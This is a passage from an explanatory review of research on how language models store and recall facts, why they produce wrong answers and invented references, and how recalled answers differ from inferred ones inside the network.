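Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the network type behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all of these strings and an equal number of new random strings labelled false.

Most of the false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the real ones, as the theory predicts. When the researchers penalised errors on real strings more heavily, the real strings' scores clustered near the top and more false strings scored as high. The results matched the theory less closely when the researchers gave real strings little weight, because the scores of both groups then spread out.

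The networks used about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. In one run, the scores carried 1.81 bits per string, against a minimum of 1.61. Even a perfectly efficient network with 1.61 bits per string would give about a third of false strings the same score as the real ones. These networks were very short of memory, so the results are weak evidence of how often a large model would make this kind of error.

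In a second experiment, Guo and Li trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 numbers. They used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The numbers were random 13-digit IDs in some runs and real ISBNs, which identify books, in others. To make false ISBNs, they took the first four digits from real ones, drew the next eight at random and calculated a valid check digit.

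In all twelve runs, the model used 14% to 22% more memory than the minimum needed for the errors it made. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

However, using memory efficiently doesn't mean using all of it. The added parameters stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 in the networks trained from scratch. Guo and Li attribute this to LoRA, which can make only limited changes to a pretrained network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per added parameter on a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which casts doubt on that explanation.

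At 2 bits per parameter, the larger set of added parameters could have held about 42 bits per number, and about 31 bits per number are enough to specify all 10,000 random IDs exactly. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and training settings, but it suggests that the Qwen model accepted false numbers because training used only a small part of the available memory, not because the memory was full.

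### Does a large model run out of room?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a network can store by training it on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. When the training text stated each fact about 1,000 times, networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

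Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. As the dataset grew, each network memorised more until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of networks and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends a good deal on the network and the training.

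At 15.2 bits per person, a model could store more than 900 million birthdays in 14 billion bits and still falsely recognize only 1% of strangers. But it also has to store grammar, arithmetic, program code and everything else in its training text, and few facts appear 1,000 times in that text.

After 100 exposures per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, their capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker, much like a website's name, to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters, far more than the 7-billion figure, and 100 passes through the data.

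Guo and Li argue that structured knowledge, such as grammar and common patterns, fills a model's memory first because it improves far more predictions than any single rare fact. They cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters got only about 40% of answers right for people who appeared four times in training. When it failed, it wrote fluent false profiles. This was probably because four exposures were too few, not because the memory was full. At 2 bits per parameter, the model had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, far more than a short profile should need.

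In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly tested the competition between rules and facts by training transformers on statements about invented relationships. Some statements were arbitrary facts, such as who someone's father is, and others followed from rules, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. When the researchers added more rules but kept the amount of training data and the network size constant, the network accepted more false versions of the arbitrary facts. The effect was smaller in larger networks.

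Memorising less doesn't solve the problem. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) counts an example as memorised if a model gives the right label after training on it but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. He considers data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. A model that ignores every rare example will do badly on that share. It can't keep only the useful ones either. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled example looks the same during training as the only example of a rare kind.

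Experiments with images and text support Feldman's theory, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how well the theory's settings represent typical datasets. The case for memorisation is even stronger for arbitrary facts, because a model cannot work them out from other examples.

### How closely the theory fits language models

Real names and facts are less random than those in the theory. If the people in the training text tend to have different kinds of names or jobs from strangers, a model can use that pattern to reject many strangers without storing anything about each person. Guo and Li designed their false ISBNs to remove most such clues. But q is an average over all falsehoods, so even if it is 1%, the rate could be much higher for near misses, such as a stranger who shares a surname and profession with somebody famous.

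The conclusion about identical scores applies to a single score that makes the best use of memory. A real model's stated confidence may be much worse than that, and another number computed from the same network could then separate facts from falsehoods better. So a poor confidence score doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The other number still couldn't exceed the general limit, which applies to any decision based on what the network has stored, however many checking steps come before it.

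The biggest difference is that Guo and Li trained their networks on millions of labelled falsehoods, while ordinary pretraining labels none. Xu, Guo and colleagues trained only on true statements, which is closer to pretraining, and still found false statements that scored as high as facts. But they set the threshold at the lowest score of any fact, so a single badly learned fact could lower it enough to accept many falsehoods. Their false statements also paired subjects from the training data with wrong answers, so the study didn't test how a network treats subjects it wasn't trained on.

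Pretraining does give a model some reason to be uncertain about people it hasn't seen. The first time it has to predict a person's birthday, it does best by spreading its probability over many dates. If it then picks a date at random, it will probably pick a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. With a false memory of the kind Guo and Li describe, the same false date should instead get the same high score on every attempt.

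## Which facts do models recall, and which do they get wrong?

Both theories suggest that models will make most of their errors on facts that rarely appear in training text. To test this, researchers need to know how often each fact appeared in a model's training text, but most companies don't publish that text. In 2022, two groups found ways around this problem.

### Counting mentions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text is public. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" To find these documents, they ran a program that recognises the names of people, places and things on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

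A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer may therefore overstate how often a fact appears in the training data by a factor of about three.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was right about 25% of the time when a question had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of the time when it had around 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder.

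Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already failed most of them. This is good evidence that repetition causes recall.

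Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. The researchers extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people who could read the text. The paper's introduction gives 10^15, so the estimate is very rough. More web text would probably not help much either, since five separately collected datasets covered largely the same facts.

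Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to collect, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They gave ten models a test called PopQA, which has 14,282 questions of 16 types, such as "Who is the author of…?" and "What sport does… play?". OpenAI's GPT-3 got 35% right overall. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, three models of very different sizes got between 15% and 19% right.

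Some of those correct answers were guesses. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and did not rise with popularity, probably because a subject's name often hints at the country. When a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Guesses can also be wrong, as when GPT-3 was asked what country Pierre is in and answered France, though the question was about the city in South Dakota. Accuracy was lower and depended more on popularity for occupations, authors and directors, which are harder to guess. The 15% to 19% is therefore higher than the share of obscure facts the models had stored.

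### What larger models changed

Much larger models were available by 2026, when *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 201 models of all sizes. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, released the study that April and later revised it. Its 1,400 questions cover facts that a model shouldn't be able to work out, many of them about founding years or the work of computer scientists.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six models, ordered from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in tier three, for example, if the third model can answer it and the second can't. Tier seven holds the questions that all six got wrong. The capital of Norway is in tier one, the year of the Battle of Hastings in tier three, and the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine, in tier five.

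Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The gain was 7 points in tier one, almost 30 in tier four and 2 in tier seven. This may explain why Mallen and colleagues saw little benefit from size on their least popular questions, since even their largest models were probably too small to recall most of those facts. Li's method creates some of this pattern by sorting questions according to which models can answer them, but only five of the 93 models were used for the sorting.

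Newer models did not recall noticeably more facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Small models improved a great deal at reasoning over the same period. This may be because better training can teach rules more efficiently but can't compress unrelated facts.

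In a 2026 review of the April version, Benjamin and Lawrence found that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. The code also raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Correcting both problems cut the study's estimate of the undisclosed size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The size estimates therefore deserve little trust, but the lack of improvement over time held up in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran.

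Li's revision leaves out 89 faulty questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. "I don't know" now scores the same as a wrong answer, so a low score can reflect caution as well as ignorance.

### Famous subjects with obscure details

Li also compared models' recall of names with their recall of founding years for the same kinds of subjects, such as universities, bridges and journals. The study measures a subject's fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

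| Wikipedia editions | Number of questions | Correct on names | Correct on years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Models' recall of names rises steadily with the subject's fame, while their recall of years rises and then falls slightly. Text can mention a famous bridge thousands of times without giving the year it opened. Li concludes that a model needs enough mentions of each fact to recall it, however famous the subject is.

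The row for the most famous subjects has only 39 questions, and Li chose questions partly to fill the difficult tiers, which may have favoured famous subjects with obscure founding years. Kandpal and colleagues offer more direct support. They found that among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy. So Dante's name could appear very often in a model's training data, and the model could still fail to learn a detail that few documents connect with him.

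Recall also depends on the kind of text that mentions a subject. After allowing for fame, Li found that the founding years of academic journals were about 20 points easier than expected, and those of towns and other places 31 points harder. References to a journal's articles repeat its name along with publication years. A town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while weather reports and match results mention the town without the date.

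The results for computer scientists are less clear. Li asked 345 questions about a researcher's field and one piece of their work. Citation counts and a related measure together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models answered correctly. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was familiar to more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were familiar to fewer than 25%. Li thinks widely used software spreads a researcher's name better than citations do. For example, every model recognised Tri Dao, whose FlashAttention software speeds up language models.

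Errors in the data weaken this part of the study. Several researchers who seemed highly cited but unknown to models had been credited with the citations of namesakes in other fields. Dan Suciu had 24,000 citations but a recognition rate of 18%. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the answer key listed his field as programming languages, although his most-cited work is on databases, so models may have lost points for a better answer.

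*KGHaluBench*, a benchmark by Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), gives more weight to facts that are usually harder for models. An album's artist, for instance, is often better documented than its record label. The benchmark asks a model for a short overview of a subject that includes three randomly chosen facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. It first checks whether the answer describes the right subject, then checks each fact separately.

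### Why founding years attract wrong answers

Li's study found wrong answers on 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. Li's explanation is that any plausible four-digit number looks like a valid year. A museum could have opened in 1887, 1911 or 1934, and a wrong year has the same form as the right one. There are roughly 500 possible years between 1500 and 2025, so a blind guess would almost never be right.

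This is probably only part of the explanation. Li's printed example of a capital question, about Norway, is in the easiest tier, and training text repeats that fact constantly, while many of the founding years belong to obscure institutions. In PopQA, accuracy on capitals depended fairly strongly on the subject's popularity. A country also has plenty of other cities that could pass for its capital, so a shortage of alternatives can't be why models make so few errors on capitals. To separate the two causes, a study would have to compare capitals and years that appear equally often in the training text.

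How often a fact is repeated in the training data largely determines whether a model has to guess it, and the number of plausible alternatives affects how often the guess is right. The table applies this to several kinds of fact. The numbers of alternatives are rough, and the results for birthdays and populations are expected rather than measured.

| Fact | Plausible wrong answers | Repetition in training text | Likely result |
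|---|---|---|---|
| A player's sport | A few dozen | In most text about the player | Often right, sometimes by guessing |
| A country's capital | The country's other large cities | Very frequent | Almost always right |
| A person's birthday | 364 | Frequent for celebrities, rare for others | Depends on the person's fame |
| An institution's founding year | About 500 | Often in one or two passages | Often wrong |
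| A town's exact population | Thousands | On a few pages, with figures that change | Usually wrong for small towns |
| A film's director | Thousands of names | In most descriptions of the film | Depends strongly on the film's fame |
| An article's title | Practically unlimited | Once in each reference to the article | Right for famous articles, often invented otherwise |

A model can guess a player's sport correctly and appear to know more than it does, but its guesses about an article's title are almost always wrong, and checking them exposes the errors.

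### Why models invent references

Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) gives a range of 19.9% to 91.4% for experiments from 2023 to 2025, so the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. Kalai and colleagues' theory gives little reason to expect invented references, since most titles appear on several web pages.

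Part of the answer is that a title can appear more than once and still be rare. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that a model will often fail to learn a title that appears on five web pages. Citations are also very unevenly distributed. Algaba and colleagues removed the references from passages in 166 machine-learning papers and asked three models to suggest what belonged there. Only 64% to 68% of the suggestions were real papers. The real ones had a median of 1,326 more citations than the papers the passages had cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

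Recent articles have had less time to collect citations, and those published after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of references that were invented rose from about 28% for those dated 2000 to almost 99% for those dated 2025.

The parts of a reference also differ greatly in how often they appear in text. A journal's name appears in every reference to any of its articles, whereas an article's title appears only in references to that article. Invented references reflect this difference. Those in Walters and Wilder's study often paired real authors with nonexistent titles, and other researchers found real journal names attached to nonexistent articles. Real references can also contain wrong details. In one set of results on medical references, only 16% to 20% of the real ones had the correct DOI, a long identifying code that few sentences mention.

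Errors in a reference tend to occur together. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. All had several wrong fields, and 66 were completely fabricated.

People usually ask models for articles on a narrow topic, which makes errors more likely than asking for the title of a specific document, such as Adam Kalai's dissertation. The model has to recall a title that fits the topic, and it can easily write one that sounds right but doesn't exist. In economics, more than 30% of GPT-3.5's references didn't exist, and its reliability fell as the prompts became more specialised.

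*GhostCite* also repeated its requests and measured how consistently the same references came back. Average stability scores reached 0.58 for real references but only 0.23 for invented ones. Most invented references therefore look more like new guesses than like the stable false memories that Guo and Li's theory predicts, though some could still come back every time, since these scores are averages.

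### How a network learns facts and starts to invent them

These studies examined models after training, whereas Zucchet and colleagues followed their small network throughout its training on invented biographies, including the pause before it began to learn facts about particular people.

During that pause, the network was learning to look back at the person's name when it had to predict a birthplace or an employer. It did this through attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier parts of a text. The researchers tested whether this mattered by training new networks with attention patterns copied from different stages of the first network's training. With patterns from after the pause, a new network had no pause at all. The first network had therefore learned how to look up facts before it had learned many of them.

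As the network in this experiment learned to recall, it lost an appropriate uncertainty about people it had never seen. During the pause, it handled these people about as well as possible, giving each city a probability that matched how often it appeared as a birthplace. Once recall began, it put too much probability on particular wrong answers.

The network remained less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had seen, even when the researchers gradually increased the number of people in training. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar name may be hard to tell from stored ones if a network of fixed size has to store many, but they did not test this.

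They also trained a network on 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. Judging by their settings, the network should have seen roughly 90 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. It answered correctly about the celebrities, but only about half the time about the others. Extra training on the others raised their accuracy to nearly 70%.

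However, no fixed number of mentions guarantees recall. When some people appeared more often than others, the pause was shorter, probably because the network could build its lookup mechanism on the frequent names and then use it for the rare ones. The order of training also mattered. A network trained first on a subset of the 128,000 people and then on all of them reached about 95% accuracy. A network trained on only 83,000 people for the whole run recalled those people almost perfectly, but they made up only 63% of the full group.

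Later training can also erase facts. When the researchers continued training the network on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented the loss. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a much simpler network without attention forgot in the same way, which suggests that new facts overwrote old ones where the network stored them. A model may therefore invent an answer even though its training text repeated the correct one many times.

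## Does a model handle an inferred answer differently from a recalled one?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace or guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words, often relied on such guesses. When asked for the native languages of French-speaking actors, BERT gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

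They then filtered LAMA, a standard test of factual knowledge, to remove questions in which the subject's name hints at the answer. One filter removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. The second used BERT's associations with names. If BERT ranked French among the top three languages in which "Jean" or "Marais" is a common name, the filter removed the question about Jean Marais. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality. With both filters, BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

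BERT seems to have earned most of the points it lost from the names, and it is unlikely that the deleted questions were just easier. The researchers also tested a version of BERT that received, in place of each name, a list of numbers representing the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia. Its score fell only from 29.1% on the full test to 28.2% on the filtered one.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

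In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used a method called PrISM to build sets of prompts for which they had good reason to think they knew how a model reached its answer. They built separate sets for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion and 13 billion), because each model has memorised different facts. PrISM distinguishes four scenarios.

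| Scenario | What the model does | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Continues a sentence that doesn't call for a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Gives the right type of answer, but changes it with the wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Gives a steady answer based on a cue in the prompt | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
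| Exact recall | Gives a steady answer from memory | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The researchers used three tests to sort the examples. They first checked whether the model had named the right type of thing, such as a place when the prompt was about a birthplace. If it had, they reworded the prompt in several ways and looked at the model's top three predictions each time. They counted an answer as confident if it appeared for at least five wordings. The guesswork set contains answers that appeared for only one.

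In the last test, the researchers checked whether a confident answer could have come from a cue instead of memory. They looked for overlap between the answer and the subject's name, and for names that the model associates with the answer. They also replaced the subject with a word such as "he" or "it". GPT-2 XL gave Canada as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, an invented person, but Canada was also among its likely answers when the subject was just "he", so the name may not have affected the answer.

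Because filters like these can miss cues, Saynova and colleagues also controlled what the model could have memorised. Their heuristics set uses names from an online fantasy name generator, so the model can't have learned facts about these subjects. The recall set uses only subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and only correct answers for which the filters found no cue. For GPT-2 XL, that left 191 facts in 1,322 prompts.

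Earlier studies of factual memory often treated a correct completion as recall. Many of them used CounterFact, a set of factual statements. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of these statements correctly, but Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the correct completions probably rely on heuristics. Of those, 335 rely on the wording of the prompt, 155 on a person's name, and 20 on both.

"Probably" may be too strong, because the filters show only that a cue was available. Of the 510 examples, 338 concern subjects popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact as well. Astrid Lindgren would be one such subject, since she is famous and has a telling name, and the filters can't determine whether the model recalled the fact or inferred it from her name. They also miss some cues, such as the surname of an invented Nina Schopenhauer, whom GPT-2 XL connected with philosophy, presumably because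 of Arthur Schopenhauer.

### What causal tracing found

To see whether the four scenarios involve different computations, Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the hidden states and the probability of the answer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the subject, which usually makes the answer much less likely.
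3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original state at one layer and one position in the text, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Suppose "Singapore" has a probability of 60% in the normal run and 10% in the noisy one. If restoring one state raises the probability to 40%, this recovers 30 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 60%. A high recovery percentage means the answer depends heavily on what the network computed at that layer and position.

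For exact recall, the middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most. Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern and concluded that these layers look up stored facts. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, mattered most. No single position stood out for heuristics.

The researchers then mixed recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts. The combined result again looked like recall, although about two-thirds of the examples were heuristics or guesswork. Averaging over correct answers can therefore make it look as if a model recalls all of them when it recalls only some.

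They also blocked attention from the last position to the subject. This reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. It had little effect on heuristics on average, but the answer became more likely when the cue was the wording and slightly less likely when the cue was a person's name, as in a guess about Lindgren.

These models do seem to process recalled and inferred answers differently, at least on average. But PrISM's heuristics prompts are about invented subjects and its recall prompts are about popular ones, so part of the difference may depend on whether the subject appeared in the model's training data at all. The patterns also changed when the researchers selected answers with low probabilities. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same texts about a famous person whose name suggests their birthplace,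 except that only one copy's data would state the birthplace, and then compare how the two copies produce the same answer.

### Could the model use this difference?

Saynova and colleagues trained a small network to identify the scenario from the causal tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For Llama 2 7B, it correctly labelled 218 of 250 recalled answers and mistook 23 of 250 heuristic answers for recalled ones.

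That is good evidence of a trace that researchers can detect, but the model has no access to it. The small network's inputs are measurements taken by running Llama 2 many times with noise and restored states, and Llama 2 never computes them when it answers a question normally.

A model could mark "Ukraine" as a guess only if an ordinary run contained a record of where the answer came from and the later layers used that record. PrISM tested neither condition. Two computations can take different paths through a network and still produce the same word with the same confidence.

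### Inferring new facts from stored ones

A name is weak evidence for a guess, and models often have stronger evidence. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) give the example of a woman called Mary. The training text describes her French childhood, French schools and French books, but never states her native language. French is a sensible answer, though it could be wrong.

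Their experiment tested which known facts models can use to infer new ones. They took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then trained models on statements such as "the emblem of Italy shows the crab", set in a fictional novel, without mentioning continents. No training sentence gave the label for Munich, so a model that answers "crab" for Munich can't have recalled it and must have used something it had already learned about the city.

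Across 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, some relations carried over to new subjects much better than others. Before the training, the researchers fitted a simple probe to read the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's name. The probe's accuracy predicted how well the new labels would carry over, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. How well the models recalled the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

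A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still fail to build on it. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert. The link between readable answers and generalisation remained strong after they controlled for recall, the number of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large body of web text.

Some wrong labels also had an identifiable source. One of the probe's three highest-ranked answers matched the wrong label in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. If a model labelled Munich "zebra", for example, its earlier hidden state may have pointed towards Asia.

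This makes recall and inference harder to tell apart than PrISM's examples suggest. An inferred label for Munich depends on stored knowledge of Munich, so detecting that the model used that knowledge would not show that it recalled the answer. The experiment scored models only by which label they ranked highest, so it doesn't show whether they would have hedged.

Mehri and Schütze question the assumption that a model should state only what its training text contains or implies, since inferences that go beyond the text are part of what makes models useful. They seem right in the case of Mary's native language, but a user would still want to know that the answer is an inference.

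### Do rules and facts use different weights?

If a network stored its rules and its facts in separate weights, it might be easier to tell which had produced an answer. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a separation in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

Loss is the penalty for bad predictions, and its curvature measures how sharply that penalty rises as the weights move in a particular direction. Averaged over a lot of text, the curvature is high in directions that many kinds of text depend on and low in directions that matter only for one memorised passage. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers and measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

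| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting training text word for word | 3–16% |

The results at the two ends of the table fit the idea that general rules and verbatim memory use different weights. The arithmetic result does not, because sums follow from rules, yet the edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as before, ending in 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

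Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised weights that little else uses. Their results don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the weights divide by how widely they are used, which is different from a division between derivable and arbitrary facts.

Among facts, accuracy hardly changed for the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. Recalling rare facts seems to depend more on weights that are used for few other texts.

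Word-for-word recitation isn't always a sign of memory either. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that the Pythia family of open models can continue exactly for 32 tokens after seeing the first 32. They sorted these passages into three types:

- Recitation, for text with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences.
- Reconstruction, for text that repeats or counts upwards in a regular pattern. A model could complete such a passage without having seen it.
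- Recollection, for everything else, including passages that appeared only a few times.

Recollection rose from 4.5% of the memorised passages in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in one with 12 billion. So larger models retain more rare text, and repetition alone doesn't explain everything they memorise. The amount of reconstruction barely grew with model size, which suggests that even the smallest model had learned to continue simple patterns.

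However, these types describe the text and how many copies of it exist, not the computation the model used to produce it. Prashanth and colleagues note that much of the "recollected" code follows patterns their rules for reconstruction didn't cover. So a model may be completing a pattern in some passages that look like memories of rare text.

### Does a model register that an answer can be worked out?

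A model must distinguish answers it can work out from answers it can only recall if it is to do unfamiliar sums without inventing birthdays. The closest evidence comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave models from four families one set of questions that called mainly for reasoning and another that called mainly for memory. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model began its answer, and subtracted the average state for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions.

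The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the questions' positions along it separated the two sets well. Within MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, position also correlated with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for a Mistral model.

Moving the hidden state along this direction also changed the answers. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards reasoning raised its score on school maths problems from 49.0% to 53.1%, and pushing it towards memory raised its score on PopQA, the test of mostly obscure facts, from 33.4% to 35.6%. The gains are modest, and the researchers knew the type of question when they chose which way to push. Still, unlike the causal tracing results, this signal is present when the model runs normally, and it can affect the output.

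In one of their examples, the model apparently reasoned when it should have recalled. Llama 3 8B was given the speed v of a sound wave and asked for the speed of a wave with four times the frequency. Its hidden state lay on the reasoning side, and it reasoned to the answer v/4. When they pushed the hidden state towards the memory side, the model correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

The direction may reflect only how the questions are worded. Maths problems and questions about famous people use different words, so a model could separate them without representing whether an answer can be worked out. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this with 400 questions and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction separated reasoning from factual questions perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a simple classifier given only the words reached 0.991.

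Hong and colleagues partly answer this objection, since their direction worked across languages, subjects and question formats. The correlation they found within MMLU-Pro also can't come from differences between tests. But GPT-4o's ratings were judgments about the question, and a physics question that requires calculation usually looks like it does.

How a question looks doesn't always show whether it can be solved. "Anna is twice as old as her brother; how old is Anna?" looks like a calculation, but nobody can work out the answer. "On which day of the week did 4 July 1826 fall?" looks like a request for a stored fact, but the answer can be calculated from the date. A model that represents solvability should treat these questions according to whether a method exists for answering them. Hong and colleagues' labels don't test whether a model does this.

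*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites other probes that predict whether written reasoning will succeed, which is closer to judging whether a question can be solved. But such a probe could rely on difficulty, since models usually solve easy problems more often, without detecting that some questions have no method for solving them.

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a model can tell an answer it can infer from one it can only guess. Researchers could test this by inventing a company where one office assigns locker numbers by a rule based on people's names and the other assigns them at random. They would train a model on the numbers of some employees at both offices, then ask about the rest in identical words, so that the model couldn't use the wording as a clue. In other training runs they would swap which office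 used the rule, so that the office's name wouldn't be a clue either.

The most important comparison is between unseen employees at the two offices. The model has no stored number for any of them, but it can work out the numbers at one office. If a probe could separate the two groups before the model answered, the hidden state would contain more than a record of which employees appeared in its training data.

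Even then, the probe might only be detecting the model's confidence, because a model that has learned the rule may compute the number at once and give it a high probability. The researchers would therefore need a rule that the model can apply only by writing out several steps. The model would have no confident answer before the first step, so a probe that succeeded at that point would be better evidence that the model represents the fact that a method exists.

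Researchers would also have to show that the model uses the signal. They could train it to say "I don't know" when asked about unseen employees whose numbers are random, then test it on a second company where one office assigns numbers by a different rule and the other assigns them at random. If the model declined to answer for the random office but worked out the numbers for the other, the signal would be affecting its choice. Changing the hidden state that carries the signal should then make the model decline to give numbers it could work out.

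### What longer reasoning can and cannot do

Written steps help with derivable questions, such as letter counting, because each step adds information that later steps can use. Evidence from 2026 shows that reasoning also helps models recall arbitrary facts they have already stored, even though those facts can't be derived step by step.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared answers from two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The questions came from a corrected version of SimpleQA and another factual test, and most needed only one fact. Reasoning improved results on both tests, and the gains were no larger for questions labelled complex.

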